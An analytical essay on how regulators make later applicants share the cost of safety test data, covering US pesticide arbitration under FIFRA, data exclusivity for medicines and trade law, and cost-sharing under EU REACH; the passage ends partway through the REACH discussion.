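In 1977 the Senate's agriculture committee put the average cost of a pesticide's health and safety data at $5 million to $7 million, according to a footnote by Boyd in the *Indiana Law Journal*. FIFRA requires the follow-on applicant to "compensate" the originator but does not specify how to divide the cost, or whether compensation should be based on cost at all. Congress did not adopt the formula the formulators had asked for, which was one and a half times the original cost, or the cost of repeating the tests if that was less, divided by market share and payable over five years.

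Under a cost-based standard, the applicant pays part of the cost of the tests, which the companies can divide equally or by market share. A value-based standard adds a payment for what the applicant gained by entering the market years earlier than if it had run its own tests. The first arbitration under the 1978 rules shows how much the two amounts can differ.

Stauffer Chemical developed butylate, a weedkiller for corn, and first registered it in 1968. The US patent expired in 1976. After the 1978 amendments, PPG Industries applied to sell its own butylate and relied on Stauffer's data. The companies could not agree on a price, and Stauffer began an arbitration that lasted months and filled 2,700 pages of transcript. The arbitrators issued a unanimous award on June 28, 1983.

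The arbitrators first calculated the cost of the data PPG had used, which came to $2.93 million in 1983 dollars. They left out studies from before 1970, unless Stauffer had resubmitted them later, and tests that largely duplicated others. They charged PPG half the total, $1.465 million, without discussing any other way to divide it.

The arbitrators also made PPG pay for the time it had saved. They reasoned that relying on Stauffer's data had let PPG start selling about five years earlier, while Stauffer had lost profits by delaying its own sales to do the testing. Because the value of those five years was hard to know in advance, they tied the payment to sales. PPG would owe 15 cents, adjusted for inflation, on every pound of butylate it sold from 1983 through 1992. After 1987, the poundage that counted in any year could not exceed PPG's best year up to then. The arbitrators expected PPG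 to sell 47.25 million pounds in the first five years, which comes to about $7.1 million. Similar sales over the next five years would bring the total to about $14 million.

The table applies each standard to the butylate data. The 20% market share is an assumption for illustration.

| Standard | PPG pays |
|---|---|
| Cost, by market share, if PPG expects 20% of sales | $586,000 |
| Cost, in equal shares | $1,465,000 |
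| The award: equal share of cost, plus payment for early entry | About $15.5 million |

PPG therefore faced a bill more than five times the cost of all the tests it had used. Stauffer claimed that the award was about $50 million too low.

Coll argues that the arbitrators misread the law. A 1972 Senate report called for "a sharing of the governmentally required cost of producing the test data", and an EPA administrative judge who decided two cases under the 1972 rules also limited payment to a share of the cost. Coll suspects that PPG's size and its "slavish" copying of Stauffer's labels influenced the arbitrators. The copying was legal because Stauffer had not copyrighted the labels. The legislative history is less decisive than Coll suggests. When Congress rewrote the payment rule in 1978, it dropped the word "reasonable" and did not enact a proposed cost-based formula. Nemajovsky concludes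 that neither the statute nor its history makes clear what compensation is reasonable.

Coll's economic objection is stronger. If a follow-on applicant must pay for all the time it saves, it may be no better off than if it had to repeat the tests, and a right to use the data for a fee becomes little different from a ban on using it. The Justice Department warned Congress in 1977 that high charges could price data "out of reach of small competing manufacturers". In the earlier example of a test that costs 100, company B earns 60 over ten years and pays 33.3 as its equal share. If repeating the test would have taken five years, a full charge for the time saved adds 30. B would then owe 63.3, more than the 60 it can earn, so it would stay out of the market.

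Tying the payment to sales eased this problem for PPG, which would owe little beyond its $1.465 million if its butylate sold poorly. But a charge on each pound, unlike a lump sum, makes each additional pound more expensive to sell, and some of that cost may reach farmers as higher prices.

The best argument for making later applicants pay more than a share of the testing cost is that originators also spend money on products that fail, while later applicants copy only the successes. The trial court in the Monsanto case found that the average company screens 20,000 chemicals for each new active ingredient it markets, and that developing a promising one typically costs $5 million to $15 million a year for several years. For ingredients first registered after 1978, however, ten years of exclusive use already reward the originator for that risk, so charging later applicants for the originator's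 delay as well would compensate the originator twice. Butylate was too old to have exclusivity, though Stauffer had sold it under patent for eight years. Cost-sharing therefore seems the better rule for most data today, as long as a period of exclusivity comes first.

Arbitrators still have to choose how to share the cost. Equal shares are simple to calculate, but a small company pays as much as a large one. Market shares charge a small entrant less but require a forecast, which each side has reason to skew in its own favor. In *FMC v. Tricon*, a 1985 arbitration over defensive data for the insecticide ethion, FMC wanted equal shares and Tricon wanted market shares. According to Coll, the arbitrators treated both as opening positions in a negotiation and refused to choose between them. They held that the cost should include interest and inflation. They also held that any market share should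 be based on projected sales, over at least the period in which companies normally spread such costs in their accounts, and should include sales in foreign countries that accept a US registration. The companies then settled.

PPG asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to set aside the butylate award, arguing that the arbitrators had no authority to charge it for more than the cost of the data. In *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co.* (1986), the court denied PPG's motion for judgment and dismissed four counts of its complaint. Because court review is so limited, an applicant ordered to pay a large award has few ways to contest it.

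Published figures for later disputes are rare. According to Taft's *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs*, Drexel Chemical paid Syngenta $1.5 million for data on the weedkiller atrazine and made three more payments after further arbitration. Drexel had a contract with another company, Albaugh, and argued that Albaugh owed it half of everything. Albaugh had ended the contract and stopped importing atrazine as soon as it received an invoice. The trial court made Albaugh pay half of what Drexel had paid before then, but no share of the later payments. Even when two companies agree to split a cost, it can be large or unpredictable enough to make one of them withdraw.

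### What the Supreme Court decided

Originators fought the 1978 rules in court for years. Monsanto argued that when EPA used its data for competitors' applications, the agency took its property without just compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. In June 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court held that test data count as property under the Fifth Amendment if state law protects them as a trade secret. Whether EPA's use of the data was a taking depended on what the government had led Monsanto to expect when the company submitted them.

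For data submitted before October 22, 1972, the Court found no taking, because FIFRA had promised neither secrecy nor exclusive use. It also found none for data submitted after September 30, 1978. By then Monsanto knew the terms, and could accept them in exchange for the right to sell its products. Between those dates, however, the statute had expressly promised to protect trade secrets. EPA's use or disclosure of data from that period would be a taking if all of these conditions held:

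- the data were a trade secret under the law of Missouri, where Monsanto had its headquarters;
- Monsanto had designated them as a trade secret when it submitted them;
- the use or disclosure broke the promise in the statute at that time;
- arbitration did not make up for the market value that the data lost.

Even then, the Court would not stop EPA from using the data. It accepted that avoiding duplicate research and letting in competitors served a public purpose, even though later applicants benefited most directly. Monsanto would have to go through arbitration before it could sue the federal government for any shortfall in compensation. The ruling leaves Congress wide freedom to make companies share data they have yet to submit, but makes it risky to break a promise about data the government already holds.

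The Court did not rule on arbitration in 1984 because Monsanto's data had not yet gone to arbitration. Thirteen large companies, including Stauffer, brought the question back the next year. They relied on Article III of the Constitution, which gives federal judicial power to judges with life tenure and protected salaries. A district court had agreed that Congress could not let arbitrators decide these disputes with almost no court review.

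In *Thomas v. Union Carbide*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on July 1, 1985. It held that Article III allows Congress to send these disputes to binding arbitration with limited court review. The right to payment came from FIFRA, not from state law, and was part of a public program for controlling dangerous products. The Court reasoned that since Congress could have had EPA charge later applicants a fee and pay the originators, it could also let the companies settle the amount between themselves. Applicants had agreed to arbitrate when they offered to pay, and courts could still intervene if an arbitrator committed misconduct or willfully misread the law.

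The Court did not decide whether a company could sue to collect an award. In the malathion dispute, a federal court in Washington held in January 2002 that it could, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002). The justices also did not decide whether "compensate" was too vague a standard for Congress to give arbitrators, and sent that argument back to the lower court. FIFRA still contains no formula for compensation, so the companies decide whether to base it on cost or value, and an arbitrator decides if they disagree.

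## Would cost-sharing have served medicines better than exclusivity?

Rius Sanjuan and colleagues propose replacing data exclusivity for medicines with cost-sharing. A generic could enter the market as soon as it passed its own tests, and its maker would contribute to the cost of the originator's trials. As far as the published record shows, no country has done this, so the two systems cannot be compared directly. The available evidence covers only how exclusivity affects prices and whether it leads to more new drugs.

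### What happened to prices

Many countries adopted data exclusivity because a trade agreement required it. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Exclusivity on the Price per Kilogram* (Palmedo, 2021) cites a review of 126 agreements signed between 1991 and 2016, 42 of which required it.

Jordan is the best-known case. Its trade agreement with the United States provides for five years of exclusivity, plus three for new uses of known compounds. In 2007 the charity Oxfam studied the medicines that companies had launched there between 2002 and 2006 and found that exclusivity had delayed generic competition for 79% of them (El Said, 2025, *Patent linkage, data exclusivity and public health*). Oxfam estimated that generics would have saved Jordan between $6.3 million and $22 million from mid-2002 to 2006. In a 2012 study, Abbott and colleagues put the loss higher, at $18 million in 2004 alone.

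The Jordanian evidence is useful because most drug companies had not patented these medicines there, so exclusivity was often the only barrier to competitors. When a drug has both a patent and exclusivity, a researcher cannot tell which one kept competitors out. The savings estimates still depend on how quickly generic companies would have entered such a small market. Oxfam also found that medicine prices had risen 20% since 2001, but this is weaker evidence because prices rise for many reasons.

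Colchicine, a gout drug, is a starker example from the United States. It was inexpensive to make and had been in use for decades when the FDA granted URL Pharma exclusivity in 2009, based on a one-week trial. The company then sued to force other manufacturers off the market, and the price of a pill rose from 9 cents to $4.85.

Studies of other countries reached similar conclusions but are harder to interpret. Shaffer and Brenner found in 2009 that new intellectual property rules in Guatemala had removed some generics from sale and delayed others. Some of the protected drugs were due to face generic competition sooner in the United States than in Guatemala. Cortés and colleagues estimated the extra cost to Colombia's public health system at $396 million. Another study forecast that medicine prices would rise 32% by 2027 under a proposed US–Thai agreement, but it modeled exclusivity together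 with longer patents.

Palmedo compared import prices for eight classes of medicine, such as penicillins and insulin products, in 42 middle- and high-income countries between 1996 and 2010. The prices are per kilogram, calculated from the value and weight of each country's imports in UN trade records. Few of the countries had exclusivity before 2000, but 35 had adopted it by 2011. After allowing for national income and the quantity imported, and in some versions of the analysis for health spending, Palmedo found that import prices rose between 2.4 and 4.5 percentage points a year faster in countries with exclusivity. In one version, they rose 3.9% a year without exclusivity and 7.6% with it. Over fifteen years, the lower rate would add 78% to a price and the higher rate would add 200%.

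Palmedo calls this a correlation. The trade records do not separate generics from originals, and they leave out medicines made locally. Governments also tended to change several laws at once. In 2006, for example, Guatemala introduced exclusivity, lengthened patents, widened the range of inventions that could be patented, and linked drug approvals to patent status.

The size of the gap is another reason for caution. Exclusivity covers only drugs approved after the law takes effect, which Palmedo describes as a handful each year, and many of those are also patented. It is hard to see how this alone could nearly double the growth in the price of all imported medicines within a few years. A country that started buying newer and more potent drugs would also pay more per kilogram, even if no drug's price had changed. However, Palmedo repeated the analysis for 21 countries with an index of how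 strict each country's exclusivity was. Exclusivity was again associated with faster price growth in three of the four versions, and in the fourth the link was not statistically significant.

The case studies are stronger evidence than the trade data that exclusivity can keep cheap generics off the market. It is uncertain how much exclusivity raises a country's total spending on medicines.

### Does exclusivity bring more new drugs?

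Higher prices may be worth paying if they lead companies to develop drugs they would otherwise drop. Goldman, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2011), in *The Benefits from Giving Makers of Conventional 'Small Molecule' Drugs Longer Exclusivity*, used a computer model to project the effects of extending the US exclusivity period from five years to twelve. They estimated that a drug's lifetime revenue would rise by about 5%, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Data exclusivity leads to pharmaceutical innovation, say researchers* (2011). They projected that companies would reinvest some of the money, leading to 228 additional drug approvals between 2020 and 2060, or nearly six a year.

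The projected health benefits were small and slow to arrive. Americans turning 55 in 2020 would gain essentially nothing. Noonan (2011) reports that the model projected a gain in life expectancy of 1.44 years for people aged 55 in 2060, compared with 1.3 years under existing law, a difference of about 1.7 months. *Societal Impact Of Extending Market Exclusivity For Conventional Drugs* (2011), a letter to the journal that published the study, objected to recommending a major legal change solely on the basis of one model's projection. The objection is fair because the model assumes that higher revenue leads to more new drugs, which is the claim in dispute. The model bases this assumption on earlier evidence but does not test it further.

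Gaessler and Wagner (2022), in *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs*, came closer to a test by studying drugs that lost a patent while still in development. Once approved, such a drug would have only data exclusivity to protect it, so its developer could expect less time on the market without competitors. Rivals may be more likely to challenge the patents on promising drugs, which would distort a simple comparison. So they used instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to isolate the variation in patent losses that is unrelated to a drug's prospects.

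Gaessler and Wagner found that a shorter expected period of market protection made a drug less likely to reach the market, and that the effect came largely from patents lost early in development. This makes sense, because a company that has yet to pay for its large trials can still save most of the money by abandoning the drug. They write that policymakers face a difficult trade-off between encouraging new drugs and keeping them affordable, and that a society unwilling to rely on patents and similar rights would need other ways to reward research.

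Their study is good evidence that companies respond to the prospect of competition. But it measures the value of time without competitors, which either a patent or data exclusivity can provide. Where a patent outlasts exclusivity, as with the blood thinner apixaban, exclusivity affects neither the price nor the developer's incentive. It can matter only for drugs with weak, short or missing patents, so its benefits and costs both come from those drugs. The consultancy Technopolis reviewed the European system for the Dutch government in 2018 and found no conclusive evidence that data exclusivity promotes innovation, as El Said notes. But an effect confined to a minority of drugs would be hard to detect, so this finding does not rule one out.

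### The case for protecting the data

Some scholars think that data exclusivity is better justified than the drug patents it supplements. Syed (2025) treats clinical data as the costly good that needs protection. A chemist can often copy a molecule cheaply but would learn little from the copy about whether it works, and finding that out is the large expense. Cook, in *Regulatory Data Protection*, similarly argues that the patent system does not protect investment in testing, and that the testing regulators demand has grown ever more extensive and expensive.

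Durvasula and Ouellette go further and would replace drug patents with regulatory exclusivity. A company usually files its patents before trials begin, so a drug that takes longer to test has less patent life left when it goes on sale. Exclusivity starts at approval, so longer testing would not shorten it. Replacing patents would also spare generic companies the kind of litigation that kept apixaban's competitors off the market after the FDA had approved them.

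Lietzan argues that exclusivity is only the time before later companies can use a shortened approval route, not a favor to first entrants. On this view, every company starts with the same duty to prove that its drug is safe and effective, and the shortened route is the special treatment. US legal history gives this view some support, because before 1984 most companies copying a drug approved after 1962 had no right to use the originator's unpublished trials.

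But a legislature could as easily start from the rule that anyone may sell a drug the government knows to be safe, and any delay would then look like a privilege for the originator. Lietzan's argument answers the charge of favoritism, but it doesn't establish how long the delay should last or whether cost-sharing would work better.

Opponents reply that the patent already pays for the trials. Yu (2019), in *Data Exclusivities and the Limits to TRIPS Harmonization*, quotes the law professor Srividhya Ragavan, who regards clinical trials as part of the risk that a company accepts in return for the profits of a patented drug. This argument holds for a drug with many years of patent left, but not for an unpatented drug, where exclusivity matters most. If Syed is right about where the cost lies, the originator of an unpatented drug needs some protection for its data, but that protection could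 be either exclusivity or a right to payment.

Exclusivity can also block generic supply in an emergency, a problem that payment for the data would avoid. In 2006, amid worry that Roche could not make enough of its flu drug Tamiflu, generic manufacturers asked the European Commission what would happen if a government allowed them to make the drug during a pandemic despite its patents. Rius Sanjuan and colleagues recount that the Commission answered that EU medicines law then contained no emergency exception to data exclusivity.

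### What world trade law requires

Any country that belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO) has to follow its 1994 agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS. Article 39.3 was the first multilateral rule on test data. It requires governments to protect certain data "against unfair commercial use". According to Yu, the duty applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- the data were undisclosed when the company submitted them;
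- they concern a medicine or an agricultural chemical;
- the product uses a new chemical entity, a term the agreement leaves undefined;
- the government required the data as a condition of approval;
- producing them took considerable effort.

Governments must also keep such data confidential unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or they take steps to prevent unfair commercial use.

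The answer then depends on what counts as unfair commercial use. Originator companies tend to read this to include approving a competitor's product on the basis of the originator's trials, which means a country has to grant a period of exclusivity. McDonald (2018), in *Setbacks In Regulatory Data Protection*, argues along these lines that a Russian decision in a case involving Novartis conflicts with TRIPS. This reading has some logic, because a separate sentence in TRIPS already forbids disclosure, so the ban on unfair use presumably adds something to it.

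A narrower reading starts from the Paris Convention, the older treaty on which Article 39 builds. The Convention forbids competition "contrary to honest practices". Stealing a rival's file would be dishonest, but a regulator that compares a generic with a drug already on sale has stolen nothing and is not engaged in commerce. In 1999 a Canadian appeals court took a similar view of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), even though that agreement expressly provided for at least five years of protection. Reichman explains that, in the court's view, if officials could approve the generic on evidence of bioequivalence, without examining the originator's confidential data, they had not relied on those data.

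Reichman also takes the narrower reading of Article 39.3, under which it does not stop a government from approving a bioequivalent product based on its own earlier decision or another country's. The article therefore does not require exclusivity. A country can still choose to make later companies pay, and Reichman considers the neglect of that option a missed opportunity.

The negotiating history supports the narrower reading, because the drafters considered an exclusivity obligation and took it out. In the late 1980s the United States proposed that governments should not use test data without the owner's consent, except "on payment of the reasonable value of use" or after a reasonable period of exclusive use. A 1990 draft backed by the United States and the European Community would have barred reliance on the data for a reasonable time, "generally no less than five years". The negotiators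 removed that sentence in 1991 because other countries opposed it. The final text mentions neither exclusivity nor a number of years.

No WTO panel has ruled on what Article 39.3 requires. The United States brought complaints against Argentina in 1999 and 2000, partly over test data, but the two governments settled in 2002.

### A payment clause that nobody used

In 2005 South Korea signed a trade agreement with the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), whose members are Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. An annex requires each party to prevent reliance on an originator's undisclosed data for "an adequate number of years". Alternatively, a party may let later applicants rely on the data "if the first applicant is adequately compensated".

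This put the choice between exclusivity and payment into a binding treaty. Reichman reported in 2009 that nobody had yet put the clause into practice, although EFTA had reportedly made the option standard in its negotiations. Korea's later agreements with the United States and the European Union instead each require at least five years of exclusivity. In the index that Palmedo used, Korea's exclusivity rules were the second strictest of 21 countries, after Hong Kong's.

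Developing countries had tactical reasons not to ask for a payment rule. Many believed that TRIPS required only protection against dishonest use, and offering to pay would have given up what they had won in the negotiations. Rius Sanjuan and colleagues heard the same objection from critics of their proposal. They replied that countries which insisted on owing nothing had often ended up accepting exclusivity. India's government reportedly considered compensation, but according to Reichman, a 2007 official report on protecting test data did not list it as an option.

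Some countries have limited exclusivity instead. El Said describes how Chile withholds exclusivity from a drug if its maker does not market it there within a year of approval. Such a rule prevents a company from blocking generics in a country where it does not sell the drug.

### How much would a generic company pay?

The Korean clause does not define "adequately compensated", and FIFRA does not define adequate compensation for pesticides either. Scholars have proposed several ways to fill this gap.

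Reichman favors a flat royalty. A generic company would pay between 1% and 4% of its sales for no more than five years, with the lower rates for poorer countries. The 4% limit comes from Canada, which until 1992 charged that rate as standard to companies that made patented drugs under a government license. Officials need to know only the generic company's own sales to apply the rule.

A royalty does not depend on what the trials cost. In *Secrecy, Monopoly, and Access to Pharmaceuticals in International Trade Law*, Fellmeth (2004) wanted payments to reflect that cost more closely. In a passage Yu quotes, Fellmeth objects to a fixed period of exclusivity because five years may be too short for a drug that needs complex trials and too long for a profitable one that was easy to test. Reichman describes two models that Fellmeth devised. One simply divides the cost. The other adjusts the royalties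 for the original spending, the time value of money, the number of companies taking part, and what each can afford.

Suppose trials cost $50 million and the first generic company arrives four years later. At 5% interest the cost has grown to $60.8 million, so if the two companies split it equally, each pays $30.4 million. The shares would fall as more companies joined, and adjusting for ability to pay would lower the bill for a company in a poor country. These adjustments make the result fairer, but the companies could dispute each one.

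Rius Sanjuan and colleagues offer countries a choice between a royalty, with 4% of net sales as the default, and a share of the cost. Under the second method, the generic company's payment for each of five years is

annual payment = test costs × 1/5 × the company's share of the world market.

In their example, the tests cost $50 million and the generic company has 0.1% of world sales. Each year for five years, the company pays 0.1% of a fifth of the cost, which comes to $10,000 a year, or $50,000 in all. If it had to split the cost equally, as PPG did for butylate, it would owe $25 million.

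Under their draft law, the originator can claim payment only if it won approval within the past five years and within one year of its first approval abroad. It must also publish the independently verified cost of the tests and the revenue the drug has earned worldwide. Generic companies owe nothing when they supply a government or a non-commercial program. They can enter the market immediately, and nobody can appeal to stop them.

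The table compares the two methods for a company with 0.1% of the world market. The sales figures are assumptions for illustration.

| Method | World sales of $1 billion a year | World sales of $200 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of $50 million in test costs | $10,000 a year | $10,000 a year |
| Royalty of 1% | $10,000 a year | $2,000 a year |
| Royalty of 4% | $40,000 a year | $8,000 a year |

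The cost-based payment is the same in both columns because the trials cost the same. A royalty is higher for a drug that sells well, whatever its trials cost, which is a defect it shares with exclusivity. But the amounts are much smaller. If the other makers of colchicine had paid a 4% royalty on a 9-cent pill, the charge would have been about a third of a cent, whereas the monopoly added $4.76.

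### Can anyone verify the cost?

Reichman's main objection to cost-based formulas is that nobody has found a satisfactory way to establish what a drug costs to develop. Kimball, Ragavan and Vegas cite estimates of $2.7 billion and $648 million. A health ministry in a small country would struggle to decide between them, and the originator has a strong incentive to favor the higher one.

Such estimates differ partly because analysts treat failed drugs and the cost of capital differently. The cost of a particular trial is easier to establish, because the company has contracts with hospitals and invoices from laboratories. Pesticide arbitrators have dealt with similar records, as in the butylate case.

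Disclosing trial costs would help, and some governments could require it without adopting cost-sharing. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI, 2017), the advocacy group that published the 2006 proposal, asked the FDA to make companies disclose the cost of each trial that supports an approval. US companies already report some of these costs when they claim a tax credit for testing drugs for rare diseases. KEI (2026) compares the amounts claimed with published estimates of trial costs. Rius Sanjuan and colleagues suggested that the World Health Organization or the World Intellectual Property Organization could keep a public database, so that countries would not each have to audit the same trial. Reichman's royalty is the more practical rule for a country that cannot check costs at all.

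### Would originators be paid twice?

A company that has already recovered its trial costs in the United States and Europe would receive further payments from generic companies elsewhere. An earlier version of the proposal, by Robert Weissman, would have capped total payments and required none in countries where the originator held a valid patent. Reichman doubts that developing countries could have negotiated such caps. It would also be nearly impossible to work out how much of the cost an originator had already recovered in richer markets.

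The market-share formula limits the problem without requiring that calculation. A country with 1% of world sales contributes at most 1% of the cost, even if generic companies take its whole market. The originator may still recover more than it spent, but exclusivity has the same fault and usually costs patients more.

### Who pays for the failures?

The model law proposed by Rius Sanjuan and colleagues would make generic companies share the cost of failed drugs by adjusting the actual trial costs for typical success rates at each phase of testing.

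The correction for failed drugs is smaller than the overall failure rate suggests, because most failures happen before the most expensive stage. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five drugs entering clinical trials wins approval. The price should then be less than five times the cost of the successful drug's trials. Say that a small first trial costs $5 million, a medium-sized second trial $10 million and a large final trial $35 million, or $50 million for all three. If 60% of drugs pass the first stage, half of those pass the second and two-thirds of those pass the third, one approval requires on average five first-stage trials, three second-stage trials and one and a half final trials.

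(5 × $5 million) + (3 × $10 million) + (1.5 × $35 million) = $107.5 million

The adjusted cost is a little more than twice the original $50 million, and it would be higher if fewer drugs succeeded. The generic company with 0.1% of the market would pay $21,500 a year instead of $10,000. A regulator could apply published success rates to every drug without investigating each originator's failures.

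### Would the payments sustain testing?

This objection is the hardest to answer. Under the market-share formula, competitors reimburse the originator only for a share of the trial costs equal to their share of the world market. If the generic companies that pay under the rule together hold 5% of world sales, they contribute $2.5 million toward trials that cost $50 million. If every country adopted the rule and generics took half the world market, they would contribute $25 million. The originator would have to earn the other half from its own sales, at prices that competition had pushed down from the start. The payments would not cover research done before the trials or, without the adjustment for risk, failed drugs.

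How much this matters depends on the country. Jordan's market is too small to affect many decisions about which drugs to develop, and companies were launching medicines there without patents. A modest contribution from generic companies would have answered the complaint about free riding, and patients could have had the generics years earlier. For countries like Jordan, cost-sharing would very probably have been better than the exclusivity they accepted. The market-share formula also addresses the worry that many small countries might together undermine research, because each would contribute in proportion to its share of sales.

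The United States and the European Union are different, because companies count on sales there to pay for drug development. For a drug with a strong patent, replacing exclusivity with payment would change little, since the patent keeps generics out anyway. The change would matter for drugs with little or no patent protection, where exclusivity may be the developer's only reward. Gaessler and Wagner's results suggest that companies would abandon some of these drugs. A payment high enough to prevent this would have to cover failed drugs, early research and a return on the investment, and that price might keep most generic companies out of the market. Reichman concludes that governments should fund clinical trials as a public good, which would remove the need for either exclusivity or payment.

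A more cautious reform for large markets would keep a period of exclusivity for new drugs, but have competitors pay for the data instead where the trial is small compared with the market that exclusivity would close. Colchicine is the obvious candidate. Even there, the royalty would have to be high enough to make the trial worth running. A 4% royalty on a 9-cent pill would bring in only $3,600 per million pills.

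## How does EU chemicals law make companies share tests and split the cost?

EU law already does for industrial chemicals roughly what Rius Sanjuan and colleagues proposed for medicines. A company that wants to sell a chemical others have tested can use their studies if it pays a share of the cost. Companies that registered the chemical earlier cannot refuse, and they get no period of exclusive use. These rules are part of REACH, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006) on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals.

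Companies have had to register chemicals under REACH since June 2008. Many of these chemicals had been on sale for decades, so lawmakers gave companies until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register them, depending on the quantity and the hazard. Often there was no single originator, because several companies had sold the same solvent or dye for years, and all of them now had to provide safety data on it. A period of exclusivity would have let the first company to file drive established competitors off the market.

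### No data, no market

Article 5 of REACH, headed "No data, no market", forbids companies to make a substance in the EU or put it on the market there until they have completed any registration the law requires. A company must generally register a substance if it makes or imports at least one tonne of it a year. To register, it files a dossier of safety data with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).

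Registering a chemical is a lighter procedure than getting a medicine approved. The company itself assesses the chemical's risks, and it can start making or importing the chemical three weeks after filing unless ECHA objects. Companies that make or import larger quantities have to file more data.

| Tonnes a year, per company | What the company has to provide | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Physical properties and short tests | Flammability, toxicity by mouth, toxicity to water fleas |
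| 10 or more | Also further tests and a chemical safety report | 28-day toxicity, short-term toxicity to fish |
| 100 or more | Also proposals for longer studies | 90-day toxicity, harm to unborn young in one species |
| 1,000 or more | Also proposals for the most demanding studies | Harm to unborn young in a second species, cancer (for some uses) |

In the two highest tonnage bands, companies propose the additional studies to ECHA before running them. Below 10 tonnes, the makers of some long-established chemicals need only provide the physical properties.

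Tonnage roughly indicates how many people a chemical reaches, and basing test requirements on it keeps testing costs in some proportion to sales. But REACH counts each company's quantity separately. If ten companies each make nine tonnes of a substance, they put 90 tonnes on the market, yet none of them has to provide the tests required from 10 tonnes.

### One registration for each substance

All companies that make or import the same substance must register it together in a joint submission under REACH. One of them, the lead registrant, first files a dossier on behalf of the others with the hazard classification, study summaries and any proposals for new tests. Each of the others then files its own details, such as how it makes the substance and what customers use it for. The companies can write the chemical safety report together or separately.

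REACH has no rule for choosing the lead registrant, and the role carries no privileges, according to ECHA's *Guidance on data sharing* (2022). But the lead registrant has some practical power, because it is often the first company a newcomer has to deal with and usually knows much more about what the studies cost than the newcomer does.

Filing together and sharing data are separate duties. Filing together gives ECHA one body of evidence on each chemical instead of the dozens of overlapping dossiers it might otherwise receive. Sharing data saves money and reduces animal testing. A company with grounds for filing its own studies can belong to the joint submission without using any of the shared ones.

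### From the inquiry to the letter of access

Suppose a company wants to import five tonnes a year of a solvent that others have already registered. It first sends ECHA an inquiry, which must identify the substance and list the data the company would otherwise need new studies to get. ECHA replies with the names and contact details of the earlier registrants and of any other company preparing to register. It also lists the studies it already has and shows which are old enough to use without payment. The newcomer may not begin new tests on vertebrate animals until it has this reply.

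The newcomer and the earlier registrants then have to establish that their products are the same substance. Chemical inventories identify substances by number, but a number sometimes covers several substances, and the same substance can have more than one number. The companies therefore compare what their products contain and decide between themselves whether they can register together. If they disagree, they can ask ECHA for help.

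This comparison is usually simpler than the bioequivalence study a generic drug needs, since it requires no volunteers. But impurities can change a substance's hazards. ECHA describes two manufacturers of one substance, each with a sound study of the same hazard. Only one study supports a hazard classification, because the two production processes leave different impurities. The manufacturers still register together, but neither can reasonably rely on the other's study of that hazard.

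The next step depends on the kind of study. If the newcomer needs a test on vertebrates, such as rats or fish, and an earlier registrant has submitted one, the newcomer must ask for it, which avoids killing more animals in a second test. For other studies, such as those on algae, bacteria or the boiling point, the newcomer can ask for the existing study or run its own. In both cases, the earlier registrants must share any study the newcomer requests.

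The duty to share covers registrants of the same chemical. A company that owns a useful study but has not registered the chemical can refuse to share it or charge what it likes. The same applies to a company whose study concerns a similar but different chemical, unless an earlier registrant has used that study to register the chemical in question.

Both sides then have to make "every effort" to agree on the data and the price without breaking competition law, which forbids them to exchange figures for production, sales or market shares. This makes it hard to split costs by market share, as some companies in pesticide disputes have wanted to do. ECHA advises companies to refer to tonnage bands where they can. A company that wants to hide its plans from competitors can appoint a representative to negotiate for it.

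If they agree, the newcomer typically pays for a letter of access, which gives it the right to refer to the full study reports in its own registration, but not necessarily copies of them. ECHA publishes most of the study summaries online, so anyone can read that a solvent did not harm rats at a certain dose, but only a company with the right to refer to the study can use that result to register.

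After the newcomer files, an earlier registrant that agreed to share its data can ask ECHA to extend the usual three-week wait by four months, and ECHA cannot refuse. This extension is the closest thing in REACH to data exclusivity, but it is much shorter than the eight years of data protection for an EU medicine.

Until 2018, different rules governed negotiations between companies that had announced in advance that they would register an existing chemical. These companies belonged to a forum for each substance and did not have to send an inquiry. The last registration deadline passed on May 31, 2018. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2019/1692 confirmed that the inquiry requirement and the rules described above apply to every substance. It also ended the validity of the advance announcements after December 31, 2019, and made clear that companies must keep sharing data after they register.

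### When a company may file its own data

A company may opt out of some or all of the shared data on any of these grounds:

- filing jointly would be disproportionately costly for it;
- filing jointly would reveal commercially sensitive information and probably cause it substantial harm;
- it disagrees with the lead registrant about which information to submit.

A company that opts out has to explain its reasons in its dossier. The third ground is useful to a company that already has a good study of its own and doesn't want to pay for the lead registrant's. But a company that opts out still can't repeat an animal test if it could have obtained the results from the others. It also has to share the data it files separately if another registrant asks for them.

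A company that opts out remains part of the joint submission and may owe a share of the administrative costs. The lead registrant could then obstruct it by refusing access until it pays. In ECHA's *Board of Appeal decision on a joint submission dispute*, the Board, which hears appeals against the agency's decisions, ruled this out for companies that use none of the shared data. Once such a company has told ECHA and the lead registrant that it is opting out, ECHA must admit it to the joint submission and need not first examine whether it made every effort to agree on terms.

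### Free use after twelve years

A company can claim payment for a study for twelve years after it submits a summary of that study. After that, any company can use the summary to register under REACH without paying, even for a different but similar chemical. The date of the experiment does not matter. If a laboratory tested a chemical in 1985 and the company submitted the summary in 2010, other companies had to pay to use it until 2022.

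As under US pesticide law, newer studies stay subject to payment after older ones become free. If a company registered in 2010 and submitted another study in 2020, newcomers will owe a share of that study's cost until 2032.

Companies that registered by the 2010 and 2013 deadlines can no longer charge for the studies they filed then. Most of the studies filed for the 2018 deadline will become free to use by the middle of 2030. A newcomer may still owe part of the cost of running the joint submission, and it must check that an old study summary meets today's requirements.

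### What the earlier companies may charge

REACH requires companies that share tests to determine the costs in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way", but at first it gave little detail about what that meant. The Directors' Contact Group, made up of senior officials and industry representatives, published advice for SIEFs, the forums for existing chemicals, in *Fair, transparent and non-discriminatory cost sharing in SIEFs* (2014). The group considered it unfair, in normal circumstances, to charge every company the same fee whatever its tonnage, and discriminatory to charge a company more simply because it had joined late.

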